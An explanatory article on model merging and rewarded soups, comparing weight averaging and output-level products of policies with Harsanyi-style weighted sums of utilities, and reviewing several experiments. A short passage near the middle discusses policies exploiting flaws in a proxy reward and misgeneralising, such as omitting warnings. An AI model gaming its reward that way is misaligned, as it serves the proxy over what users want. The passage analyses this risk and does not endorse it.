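# Model merging and rewarded soups as tests of merging utility functions

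## What is a merger of utility functions, and how would it show in a neural network?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by averaging their weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine what a network computes. Since 2023, researchers have done this with networks trained for different goals. For example, one copy of a language model might learn to write complete summaries and another to write factually careful ones. A developer can then tilt the merged network towards either goal by changing each copy's share of the average.

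Economists and decision theorists have an older account of how two sets of goals can become one. Suppose that two agents each have a utility function, a numerical scale of how good every outcome is for that agent. They could let a new agent act for them both, with a utility function that is a weighted sum of theirs. Averaging the weights of two neural networks may be a practical version of this merger, depending on exactly what is added to what. The word "weights" can mean either the agents' shares in the sum or the numbers inside a network.

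### Two agents build a third

Dai (2008), in the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Trading involves the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each company knows things the other does not, while merging involves costs that arise when the interests of the people who run the firm differ from the firm's own. Two AI systems would face the same choice, but could merge more easily. They could create a third system that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer to it everything they know and own. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new system optimises the agreed function. Dai inferred that a society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one, but Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, soon added that some pairs of rational agents might accept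 only a merger that standard decision theory counts as irrational.

The usual reason for using a weighted sum, rather than a product or a rule that favours whoever is worse off, is a theorem about individuals and society that Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Applied to a merger, the theorem has two premises. The first is that both parties and the merged agent satisfy expected-utility theory, meaning that each ranks risky prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. The second is that the merged agent respects unanimity. If both parties find one prospect at least as good as another, so does the merged agent, and if one of them also finds it strictly better, the merged agent prefers it. It follows that the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with positive weights.

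*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum using an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, receive fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. On the merged scale, bananas for both are worth 1 and coconuts for both are worth 0. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob are together worth *w*, and a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob are together worth *v*.

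Now compare two coin tosses. In the shared toss, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails brings both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has even odds of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob even odds of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the merged ranking must be indifferent too. The shared toss is worth half of *x*, the merged value of apple and strawberry together; the split toss is worth half of *aw* plus half of *sv*. Hence *x* = *aw* + *sv*. With *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.8 and both weights at one half, apple and strawberry together are worth 0.7. (Anyone who cares how luck falls between Ann and Bob will object at exactly this step.)

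The signs of the weights depend on the strength of the unanimity premise, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the merged agent need only be indifferent wherever all the parties are indifferent, its utility is still a weighted sum of theirs, but a party's weight can be negative, and the merged agent may then work against that party. If it must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever all the parties do, no weight is negative. Adding the strict clause makes every weight positive. The weights are unique, up to a common factor, if for each party there is some pair of lotteries over which only that party has a preference.

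The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten changes no ranking. So "equal weights" means nothing until someone fixes the scales. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* defends one rule, which is rescaling each bargainer's utility to run from zero to one and then adding the results.

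Two agents with something to lose would presumably bargain over the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two players who build one machine and must settle how far it serves each of them. Critch proved that a plan of action for the machine is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for both players, exactly when it maximises

w₁ · E[U₁] + w₂ · E[U₂]

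for some non-negative weights, where E[U₁] and E[U₂] are the utilities that the players expect. The reason is geometrical. Plot each plan as a point, with one player's expected utility on each axis. The machine may toss a coin at the outset to decide which plan to run, so the points fill a region without dents. For every point on the region's upper-right edge there is a straight line that touches the region there and does not cut into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. To bargain over a place on the edge is therefore very nearly to bargain over weights. If the players share their beliefs, the result is Harsanyi's sum; if they do not, one fixed sum of utilities can leave both worse off by their own lights.

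### Rewards in place of utilities

Dai's two AIs can add their utility functions because they know what these functions are. A trained neural network has no line of code that states a utility function. The machine-learning version of the merger therefore starts from a reward, a function that developers write or train to score a model's output, and uses it in place of an agent's utility function.

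A language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text and then usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights so that outputs the reward model scores highly become more probable. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) call this score a proxy reward because it only approximates what users want.

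Most developers also add a brake. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With a KL penalty, training maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R(x, y) is the reward for output y to input x, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β holds the policy close to the reference model. A small β lets it move further for the sake of reward, including reward that comes from errors in the reward model. Even ideal training with this penalty does not produce a pure maximiser of R. It produces the best compromise between R and staying put.

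Suppose a developer makes two copies of the same reference model and fine-tunes one on a reward for helpfulness and the other on a reward for brevity. These copies are the parent models. Long, thorough answers tend to score high on helpfulness and low on brevity, so past a certain point neither reward can rise unless the other falls. The outcomes at which this happens form the Pareto front. Nobody knows where the front lies for real networks. Rame and colleagues observe that a better starting model, better data or a better algorithm could always push it outwards, so they define it relative to a fixed training procedure.

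### Three things one can add

With two rewards and two parents in hand, a developer can combine the rewards, the parents' output probabilities or the parents' weights.

To combine the rewards, the developer trains one model on μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂, where each preference weight μ is a reward's share of the sum and the weights add up to one. This jointly trained model is a utility merger by construction, with rewards standing in for utilities, because its training objective is the weighted sum itself. Training can still fall short of that objective. The parties must agree on the weights before training starts, and changing them requires a new training run. Small changes in preference can call for quite different policies, so Rame and colleagues estimate that covering the Pareto front takes practically one network for each possible preference.

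Combining the probabilities, a method called multi-objective decoding, leaves both parents unchanged. At each step, the system takes the probabilities that the two parents assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word), forms a weighted combination, and picks the token from it. The parties can change each parent's share of the combination at any time without more training, but they must run both networks whenever they use the system. Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone note in *Model Merging*, a 2025 tutorial, that the time and memory needed by systems that combine predictions generally grow in proportion to the number of models.

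Averaging the parents' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, gives one merged model with weights λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂, where the merging coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ are the parents' shares in the average. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent. The family of merged models produced by varying the coefficients is called a rewarded soup.

Only joint training uses the weighted sum of rewards. When a developer combines probabilities or averages weights, the calculation uses no rewards, so the claim that the result maximises μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ is a conjecture that needs a proof or an experiment. For averaged weights it is not even an obvious conjecture, because networks are not linear. For example, a tiny network might output the product of its two weights. If one parent has weights 1 and 3 and the other has weights 3 and 1, both output 3, but their average has weights 2 and 2 and outputs 4.

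### The front test, the coefficient test and the choice test

"Does merging work?" can mean at least three things, and a merged model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

The front test checks whether, for each jointly trained model, some merged model reaches a trade-off with scores about as good. The coefficient test fixes the preference weights μ, sets the merging coefficients λ = μ, and checks whether any other merge would have done better on the μ-weighted sum. The choice test checks whether the merged model makes the same individual decisions on new inputs as a maximiser of the weighted sum would.

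The front test and the coefficient test can give different results, as these invented scores on a scale from 0 to 100 show. The share in the left-hand column is the preference weight on helpfulness for the jointly trained models and the helpful parent's merging coefficient for the merged models.

| Share for helpfulness | Jointly trained: helpfulness, brevity | Merged: helpfulness, brevity | Merged: score at equal preference weights |
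|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 100 | 20, 100 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 50, 92 | 75, 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 75, 75 | 92, 50 | 71 |
| 0.75 | 92, 50 | 98, 30 | 64 |
| 1 | 100, 20 | 100, 20 | 60 |

No jointly trained model beats any of these merged models on both rewards. Suppose also that a merge with a coefficient of about 0.1 scores 50 and 92. Then the soup covers everything that joint training reached, and it passes the front test. But if the parties agree on equal preference weights and the developer sets λ to 0.5, they get a model that scores 92 and 50. Joint training would have produced that model for weights of three to one in favour of helpfulness. The best merge for equal weights has a coefficient of 0.25, so the soup fails the coefficient test.

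This failure hardly matters to a developer who can try a dozen merges and keep the one with the best scores. It is serious for parties who negotiate shares and want the agreement carried out, because the number in the contract does not have the effect they expect. Rame and colleagues prove that if the soup covers the Pareto front, then for any preference weights *some* merging coefficients λ give an optimal model, but they do not prove that those coefficients equal the preference weights. Setting them equal is a practical rule that they tried, alongside choosing λ on separate data.

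Arbitrary units like Ann's are also a reason to expect trouble with setting λ = μ. Suppose that a developer trains the parents without a KL penalty and then multiplies the brevity reward by ten. The same outputs still score highest, so the ideal brevity parent and the equal merge stay the same. But brevity now dominates the equal-weighted sum of rewards. So λ = μ cannot be right for every choice of units, and any claim that the coefficients mean what the agreed weights mean depends on the scale of the rewards. (With a KL penalty, the brevity parent does change, because multiplying its reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.)

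The choice test is needed because the scores in the table are averages over many prompts. A maximiser of the equal-weighted sum trades helpfulness for brevity at the same rate on every prompt, giving up ten points of helpfulness whenever it gains more than ten points of brevity. A merged model might instead ramble on cooking prompts and be curt on medical ones, yet still have decent averages. If its averages were the best possible, this could not happen on the prompts that went into them, since every bad trade would lower the total. But an actual front test compares one imperfect network with another, and it gives no information about the kinds of prompt it left out.

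### Where the analogy is weak

The parents in a soup start as copies of one model. Harsanyi's theorem holds for any two agents that meet its premises, however different they are, but averaging requires two networks of the same shape whose weights play corresponding roles. Raffel and colleagues explain that identical architecture is not enough, because reordering the units inside a network need not change what it computes. Two networks trained from separate random starts may therefore hold the same skills in different places, and averaging their weights then scrambles those skills. (The toy network with weights 1, 3 and 3, 1 is an example.) Networks that share the first part of their training usually avoid this problem, so a successful soup is weak evidence about two AI systems with separate histories. If a soup fails, the cause may be that averaging is a crude way to build the merged agent,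 which would not be evidence against weighted sums.

In a soup, a developer or a user picks the shares, μ. The parent models don't negotiate over them or choose whether to merge. Independent agents bargaining over a merger can walk away or exaggerate what they want, which causes much of the difficulty of merging them. Experiments on soups don't test this bargaining, because they start with μ already given.

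The weakest assumption is probably that a network's goal matches the reward it was trained on. Rame and colleagues concede that a policy may exploit flaws in a proxy reward, and that training risks goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns to pursue something that only correlated with the reward during training. The brevity parent, for instance, might have learned to leave out warnings because they came at the end of long answers in its training data, and it would still score very well on brevity. Merging this parent with the helpful one would then combine helpfulness with a habit of omitting warnings. The front and coefficient tests might miss this habit, since both rely on the same two rewards. The choice test is more likely to reveal it, if it includes prompts on which a warning matters. Harsanyi's premises also require both parents and the merged agent to have utility functions,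 and it is unsettled whether a fine-tuned network has anything that definite.

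## How does a rewarded soup work, and what did the first experiments find?

Rame and colleagues presented rewarded soups at NeurIPS in 2023. They tested the method on the language model LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters), an image generator (2.2 billion), and smaller networks for other tasks. The results show what the front test and the coefficient test look like in practice, and where soups first fell short. But these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results don't predict how current systems would behave.

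### The recipe

A developer makes a rewarded soup in four steps.

1. Take one reference model that can already do the task passably. For the language experiments, this was LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers.
2. Make one copy for each reward and run reinforcement learning on each copy separately. Only the reward differs between runs.
3. Average the weights of the resulting parents, with merging coefficients that are not negative and add up to one.
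4. Choose λ. The developer can build a number of merges, score them on examples kept aside for the purpose, and keep the one that the user likes best, or can simply set λ = μ.

In the language experiments, the parent models differed in only a small part of the network, because Rame and colleagues froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen layers. In the captioning experiments, they also tried training every layer, and the soup still worked.

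A rewarded soup takes one training run per reward. Joint training needs a new run for each set of preference weights, so trying weights in steps of a tenth would take 11 runs for two rewards and 286 for four. Comparing 286 merges still means building and scoring each one, but this requires only generating sample outputs, with no more training.

To compare how many training runs each method needs, Rame and colleagues imagined users whose preference weights are spread evenly between two rewards. Each user gets the best of 11 merges made from two runs, or the best of M jointly trained models. Joint training matched the soup only when M was well above two. This comparison favours the soup because it assumes that the whole range of preferences matters. Two parties who have permanently agreed on μ need only one joint training run, instead of the two runs a soup requires.

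### Two working hypotheses

The recipe depends on two assumptions. The first is that averaging does not destroy what the parents learned. If R_k(θ) is the average score on reward k of a model with weights θ, then for every reward and every choice of coefficients

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_NR_k(θ_N).

The hypothesis requires a merge to score at least the weighted average of its parents' scores on every reward. If one parent scores 100 on helpfulness and the other 20, their equal merge must score at least 60. A developer would get the same weighted average by tossing a weighted coin for each prompt to decide which parent answers it. The hypothesis extends linear mode connectivity, the earlier finding that performance stays high along the straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

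The second assumption is that the soup covers the Pareto front. For every point on the front, some merge in the set

{λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N : λ_i ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1}

reaches it. This is the front test in its strictest form.

Neither hypothesis implies the other. The invented soup for helpfulness and brevity in the previous section covers everything that joint training reached, so it satisfies the second hypothesis, but it fails the first because its equal merge scores 50 on brevity instead of the required 60. A soup whose scores lie exactly on the straight line between the parents' scores satisfies the first hypothesis, but it would fail the second if joint training beat it everywhere except at the ends, which might happen.

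Rame and colleagues usually plot one reward against the other and count the first hypothesis as confirmed if the merges lie above the straight line between the parents. The invented soup also passes that check. The plots therefore show that merging offers better trade-offs than some weighted coin toss between the parents, but not that each reward at a given λ at least matches the λ-weighted average of the parents' rewards.

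Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights. For real networks, they call the claims working hypotheses and test them by experiment.

### Summaries and captions

In the main language experiment, LLaMA-7B wrote one-sentence summaries of Reuters news stories. One reward model scored how complete a summary was, and another how factual. Rame and colleagues trained one parent on each reward and several joint models on different weighted sums of the two. They repeated the experiment with Reddit posts.

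They compared the two fronts by hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for the soup and 0.340 for joint training, so joint training was about 8% better. On Reddit, it was 1.176 for the soup and 1.186 for joint training. This is a tie, because the difference is less than 1% and there were no repeated runs to show how much the areas vary by chance.

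One example, a story about mobs in Malawi that attacked suspected vampires, illustrates how the merging coefficient affected the text. The completeness parent mentioned the killings, the United Nations, the US embassy and its no-go zones, and ran out of space mid-sentence. The merged model with a 0.8 share for the factuality parent mentioned only arrests, deaths and violence. The factuality parent alone wrote "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." That parent may have learned to avoid errors by leaving things out, though one story isn't enough to establish this. The merged models' text stayed grammatical throughout.

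The other language tasks are weaker tests of merging different goals. For answers to technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Each of these tasks also had only one jointly trained model for comparison, with equal preference weights.

Rame and colleagues also trained a network to caption photographs, rewarding it with standard measures of overlap with captions written by people. BLEU1 measures how many of the words in the network's caption also occur in the human captions, and ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the network's caption covers. Training on BLEU1 alone lowered the ROUGE score somewhat. The soup and joint training both had a hypervolume of 0.140.

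In a further check on this pair, averaging two parents trained on the *same* reward, with the data in a different order, covered only a small stretch of the front. The range of trade-offs therefore comes from the difference between the rewards. In a second check, adding the jointly trained model to the mix improved the front. This counts against the second hypothesis, because the original soup had not covered the whole front, even on a pair of rewards where it tied with joint training.

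### Do the coefficients match the preferences?

Rame and colleagues used the same pair to test how to choose the merging coefficient λ. For a range of preference weights μ on BLEU1 and ROUGE, they compared the merge with λ = μ to the best available merge. Setting λ = μ scored close to the best merge, and so did choosing λ on separate images.

This result is a success, but in an easy case. BLEU1 and ROUGE both run from zero to one and compare a caption with the same human captions, so the problem of arbitrary units hardly arises. The result gives little reason to expect λ = μ to work for, for example, safety and helpfulness scores from separately trained reward models.

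Rame and colleagues then scored the merges on measures that neither parent had trained on and that no weighted sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE reproduces. The merges scored better than either parent. The best λ depended on the measure. For BLEU2, which also counts matching pairs of words, it gave the ROUGE parent only a small share. Joint training with different preference weights produced similar curves, so the gain seems to come from mixing the two goals, whether by merging or by joint training. However, a user whose real aim isn't captured by a weighted sum of the two rewards has no μ to copy into λ, and can only find a good merge by trying several.

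### Pictures and a walking robot

In image generation, the two rewards were aesthetic scores. One, called ava, came from a model trained on 250,000 images, and the other, cafe, from a model trained on 3,500 photographs and manga-style drawings. Rame and colleagues used a simpler training method than full reinforcement learning. They generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half, and fine-tuned the generator on the rest, giving more weight to images with higher rewards.

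The soup's front lay above the front from joint training. Merges with a 10% or 20% share of the cafe parent even beat the ava parent on the ava score, so the ava parent was not the best possible model for its own reward. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging reduces the random variation between training runs, as it does when all the parents share one goal. A soup can therefore beat joint training without being a better merger of the two goals, because joint training is an imperfect benchmark.

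The locomotion experiment comes closest to the algebra of merging utility functions. A simulated humanoid's reward was its speed minus α times a measure of its effort. The risky parent trained with α = 0 and the cautious parent with α = 1. The average of their rewards is the same formula with α = 0.5, and the model trained on it scored slightly better than the soup's front. All of these policies started from one that could already walk, which gave them the shared starting point that weight averaging needs.

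Merging specialists sometimes produces nothing new. In another task, a network had to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. Three parent networks specialised in small, medium and large objects respectively. Averaging them equally roughly recovered the reference model's performance, and joint training on all three sizes did no better.

### The exceptions

Rame and colleagues report two cases in which joint training clearly outperformed the soup. One involved METEOR, a captioning measure that also accepts synonyms. Fine-tuning on METEOR made the other scores worse, and joint training on BLEU1 and METEOR gave better results than the soup.

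The other case added a third reward to image generation, a detector (labeled nsfw, for "not safe for work") that estimates how likely an image is to be safe for work. The detector flagged good images more often than poor ones, so its reward conflicted with both aesthetic scores. With all three rewards, the jointly trained model scored higher than the soup.

From these cases and the successful ones, Rame and colleagues conclude that soups do better, relative to joint training, when the rewards are more alike. Opposed rewards probably drive the parents' weights further apart, and the straight line between them may then pass through weights that perform poorly. This is a problem for treating soups as mergers between agents, because the method is weakest when agents disagree, and agents with similar goals have little to negotiate. But the evidence comes from a handful of reward combinations in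 two tasks, and Rame and colleagues identified the pattern after seeing the results.

As a remedy, they propose training one model on all the rewards together, making copies, specialising each copy on one reward, and then averaging the copies. The copies would then start from a compromise between the rewards, but this would require another training run, and someone would have to choose the preference weights for that run in advance.

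### Soups for personal preferences

Four months after the first soups, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on preferences written to conflict. The experiments started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. An answer could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. These three pairs give six preferences, and choosing one from each pair gives eight kinds of user.

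Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers according to each preference, trained a reward model on its choices, and ran reinforcement learning once per preference. For each user, they averaged the weights of the three models that matched the user's preferences. They mainly compared this method with a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. This is a slightly different kind of joint training, because one network has to learn every compromise.

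They then compared the answers of all the methods in pairs. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others, ignoring ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized soup | 55.23% | 55.29% |
| Joint training with preferences in the prompt | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Supervised training on answers GPT-4 preferred | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
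| Ordinary training on general preferences | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Tulu-7B unchanged | 44.04% | 42.36% |

In direct comparisons of the soup with joint training, GPT-4 preferred the soup by 174 to 154, but people preferred joint training by 86 to 67. Neither margin is convincing. If each verdict were an independent toss of a fair coin, a gap at least as large would occur about one time in four for GPT-4 and one time in seven for the human judges. Jang and colleagues also chose training checkpoints by their reward on the same 50 prompts that they used for evaluation, which makes the trained methods look better than they would on new prompts.

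The preferences conflicted less than they seem to. No user wanted an answer that was both concise and informative, so no soup combined the models trained for those two preferences. The soups combined preferences on different dimensions, such as level and tone, which one answer can often satisfy together. The experiment therefore gives more support for merging compatible goals than for using merging to settle a conflict.

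Jang and colleagues also showed how easily a developer can add preferences to a soup. They introduced two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of user types to 16. They needed only two new training runs for the soup, but had to retrain the joint model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the soup in 59.06% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie; people did not judge this round. With ten pairs of opposed preferences, a soup would need 20 parent models, while a joint model would have to learn 1,024 combinations.

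A win rate measures how often one answer is preferred to another, so both answers can still be poor. The soup for a simple, concise and friendly answer produced a warning not to be "a herhang goiter" when asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb.

### The reference model as a parent

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used averaging for a related compromise, between a reward and the KL penalty. They wanted Gemma 7B, a Google language model, to score well on one reward model without drifting far from the reference model and forgetting what it knew. One can also treat this as a merger, in which the trained model stands for the reward and the reference model stands for the KL penalty, which it minimises perfectly because its divergence from itself is zero.

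Their method averages weights at three stages. During each run, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent weights, so the restraint loosens as training goes on. Next, they merge several policies that differ only in the order in which they saw the prompts. Finally, they move the merged weights part of the way back to the start:

θ(η) = (1 − η)θ_start + ηθ_merged.

At η = 1 the model has a high reward and a high KL divergence, and at η = 0 it is the starting model. As η falls, KL falls proportionally faster than reward. The resulting trade-offs were better than those the policies passed through during training. A developer can therefore adjust the restraint after training, without a new run at a different β.

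The middle stage also shows that plain averaging can pull a soup back towards the reference model. A parent's task vector is its weights minus the reference model's weights. Ramé and colleagues found that the task vectors of their policies were nearly at right angles, and the average of two such vectors of equal length is only about 71% as long as either. In their tests, plain averaging mainly lowered KL and raised the reward only a little. They preferred spherical interpolation, which in an equal merge of two multiplies each task vector by about 0.71 instead of 0.5 and so preserves the length. If the task vectors of parents trained on different rewards are also nearly at right angles, an equal soup of four would end up only about half as far from the reference model as its parents. Every party would then lose some influence to the reference model, which was not part of the agreement.

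Ramé and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, starting each round from a merge with η = 0.3. They compared their models with the open model Mixtral on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better". A single run scored 0.07, while the merged model scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three. Two more rounds brought no further gain.

Most of these policies were trained on the same reward, so merging them provides little evidence about merging different goals. The exception is a policy trained with a small penalty for each unit of length, to curb the long answers that reward models tend to encourage. Ramé and colleagues merged it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merged policy gave shorter answers than training without the penalty did, and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. They did not compare it with a policy trained on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards,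 which would halve the penalty.

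## Can two trained models be combined at output so that they maximise the weighted sum exactly?

Averaging two parents' weights comes with no general guarantee, so developers have to build each soup and measure it. If ideal training with the same KL penalty produced both parents from the same reference model, a formula can combine their output probabilities into exactly the policy that ideal joint training would produce. However, problems arise when a language model has to apply this formula one token at a time.

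### The product of the parents

Take a single prompt. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Now define another policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the training objective and most of it cancels:

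E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Ideal training multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales.

Two ideal parents therefore have probabilities π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r₁/β) and π₂ ∝ π_ref · exp(r₂/β), where ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". Raise each to the power of its preference weight and multiply:

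π₁^μ₁ · π₂^μ₂ ∝ π_ref · exp((μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂)/β).

The reference model appears to the first power because the preference weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the best policy for the reward μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ under the same penalty, which is the policy that joint training is meant to find. Computing the left-hand side doesn't require knowing the rewards.

In this ideal case, the correct share for each parent is exactly its preference weight, so the product passes the coefficient test. It also passes the choice test, because the derivation holds for each prompt separately. But the product maximises the weighted sum minus the KL penalty, not the weighted sum alone, and these two targets can give different results in experiments.

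Real parents are not ideal, but any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. The product is always optimal for the weighted sum of the parents' implicit rewards. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) state the same fact without mentioning rewards in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*. However the parents were trained, their product is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to them. If a brevity parent had a habit of leaving out warnings, the product would therefore give that habit the parent's full weight.

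### Why a merger is better than a coin toss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and β = 1. The first party likes response A best, the second likes B best, and both like C, a compromise, nearly as much as their favourite.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second reward | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First parent's probabilities | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
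| Second parent's probabilities | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Coin toss between the parents | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Product with equal weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The coin toss averages the two parents' probabilities, so C stays at 0.35. The product lowers the probabilities of A and B, on which the parents differ, and C becomes the most likely response after rescaling. Each party expects a reward of about 1.23 from the product, compared with 1.17 from the coin toss.

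The difference grows as the penalty weakens. At β = 0.1 each parent nearly always gives its own party's favourite, so the coin toss produces C less than 1% of the time, while the product produces it about 99% of the time. This is the practical difference between merging utility functions and taking turns, at least when a good compromise exists.

### The harder-trained parent counts for more

If the developer trained the parents with different penalties, β₁ and β₂, the same algebra gives

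π₁^μ₁ · π₂^μ₂ ∝ π_ref · exp((μ₁/β₁)r₁ + (μ₂/β₂)r₂).

If the agreed weights μ₁ and μ₂ are used as the parents' shares, the effective weights are μ₁/β₁ and μ₂/β₂. If the first parent's penalty in the example is halved to β₁ = 0.5, equal shares favour the first party by two to one, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.38, 0.14 and 0.48. To carry out an agreement on equal weights, the developer would have to give the first parent a one-third share and the second two thirds. In general, the shares should be proportional to μ₁β₁ and μ₂β₂.

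This also settles the question of units. Rescaling a reward has the same effect on its parent as changing β, so the product adds the rewards in whatever units the developer used in training. Parties who agree on μ must also agree on those units and on how hard to train each parent. A party that controlled its own parent's training could gain influence by lowering β, without changing the shares in the contract. The β in the training settings may also be a poor guide to the effective β, because developers often stop runs before they converge.

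The shares need not add up to one if the system also runs the reference model. Combining a single parent with the reference model as π_ref^(1−η) · π₁^η gives the ideal policy for a penalty of β/η. This is the output-level counterpart of moving a model's weights part of the way back to their starting values, as Ramé and colleagues did, but here the resulting penalty is known in advance.

### One token at a time

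Sampling from the product requires the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it means scoring every possible response. This is easy with three possible responses but infeasible when responses are a few hundred tokens long.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, applied the product to each token instead. Their rule for multi-objective decoding picks the token s with the highest value of

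μ₁ log π₁(s) + μ₂ log π₂(s).

The rule uses only the parents' probabilities, so the parents can differ in size and architecture as long as they share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. How their weights are arranged doesn't matter either. Shi and colleagues reversed the signs of two sets of weights in the last two layers of one parent, changes that cancel out and leave its outputs the same. This made the soup from that parent noticeably worse but didn't affect multi-objective decoding.

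Shi and colleagues' main theorem concerns whole responses. If a system could find the response with the highest product, no other response with at least as much weighted reward would be more probable under the reference model. This guarantee concerns the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model, and the developer does not choose in advance how much reward the winning response must have. In practice, their method chooses one token at a time instead of searching over whole responses, which they list among its limitations.

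The token rule can give the wrong probabilities for whole answers, as a small example by Kurennoy and colleagues shows. Two parents with equal shares write two-token answers. Both give the first token "0" a probability of 3/8 and "1" a probability of 5/8. After "0", both consider the two possible second tokens equally likely. After "1", each gives a different second token a probability of 0.9. The product over whole answers makes all four answers equally likely, so each first token should come up half the time. The token rule picks "1" with probability 5/8 because the parents agree on the first token, and their disagreement over the second doesn't affect how the rule picks the first.

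If both parents instead gave each first token a probability of one half, the token rule would favour neither, whereas the product over whole answers would choose "0", the branch where the parents agree, 5/8 of the time. A merged agent that plans ahead avoids situations in which its two sets of goals conflict, which the token rule can't do, however good the parents are.

Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction that samples several complete answers with the token rule and records the disagreement between the parent models at every token. It starts with the first answer and considers the others in turn. It always switches to an answer with less total disagreement than the current one, and only sometimes switches to one with more. In the original example, one such step lowers the probability of the branch where the parents disagree more from 5/8 to 17/32.

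They tested this on a small model from Google's Gemma family, with one set of adapters trained for accuracy and another for brevity. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, choosing among three answers raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over the token rule and shortened the answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Both goals improved at once, so the token rule had been leaving something on the table. (A simple majority vote among 17 answers was more accurate still than the correction with the same 17, though its answers were longer.)

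With a helpfulness and a harmlessness specialist, choosing among 17 answers brought the output closer to the product, but the weighted reward fell at two of the three settings of the shares. At the third, the change was too small to tell whether the reward had risen or fallen. Harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell. Kurennoy and colleagues note that even with ideal specialists, the guarantee covers the weighted sum with the KL penalty, which the raw score leaves out, and these specialists were only approximately ideal.

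The correction also scales poorly. It can only select from answers that the token rule generated, and the number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with length. For an answer made of 300 copies of the original two-token choice, their theorem implies that it takes about 16,000 candidates just to reduce the error to roughly one half, where zero is a perfect match and one is a complete mismatch.

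### Without a penalty, the parents carry too little information

Shi and colleagues prove that merging requires the KL penalty or one like it, even though the penalty keeps the parents from being pure maximisers. Their example has two rewards, four responses and no penalty.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Equal-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
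| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
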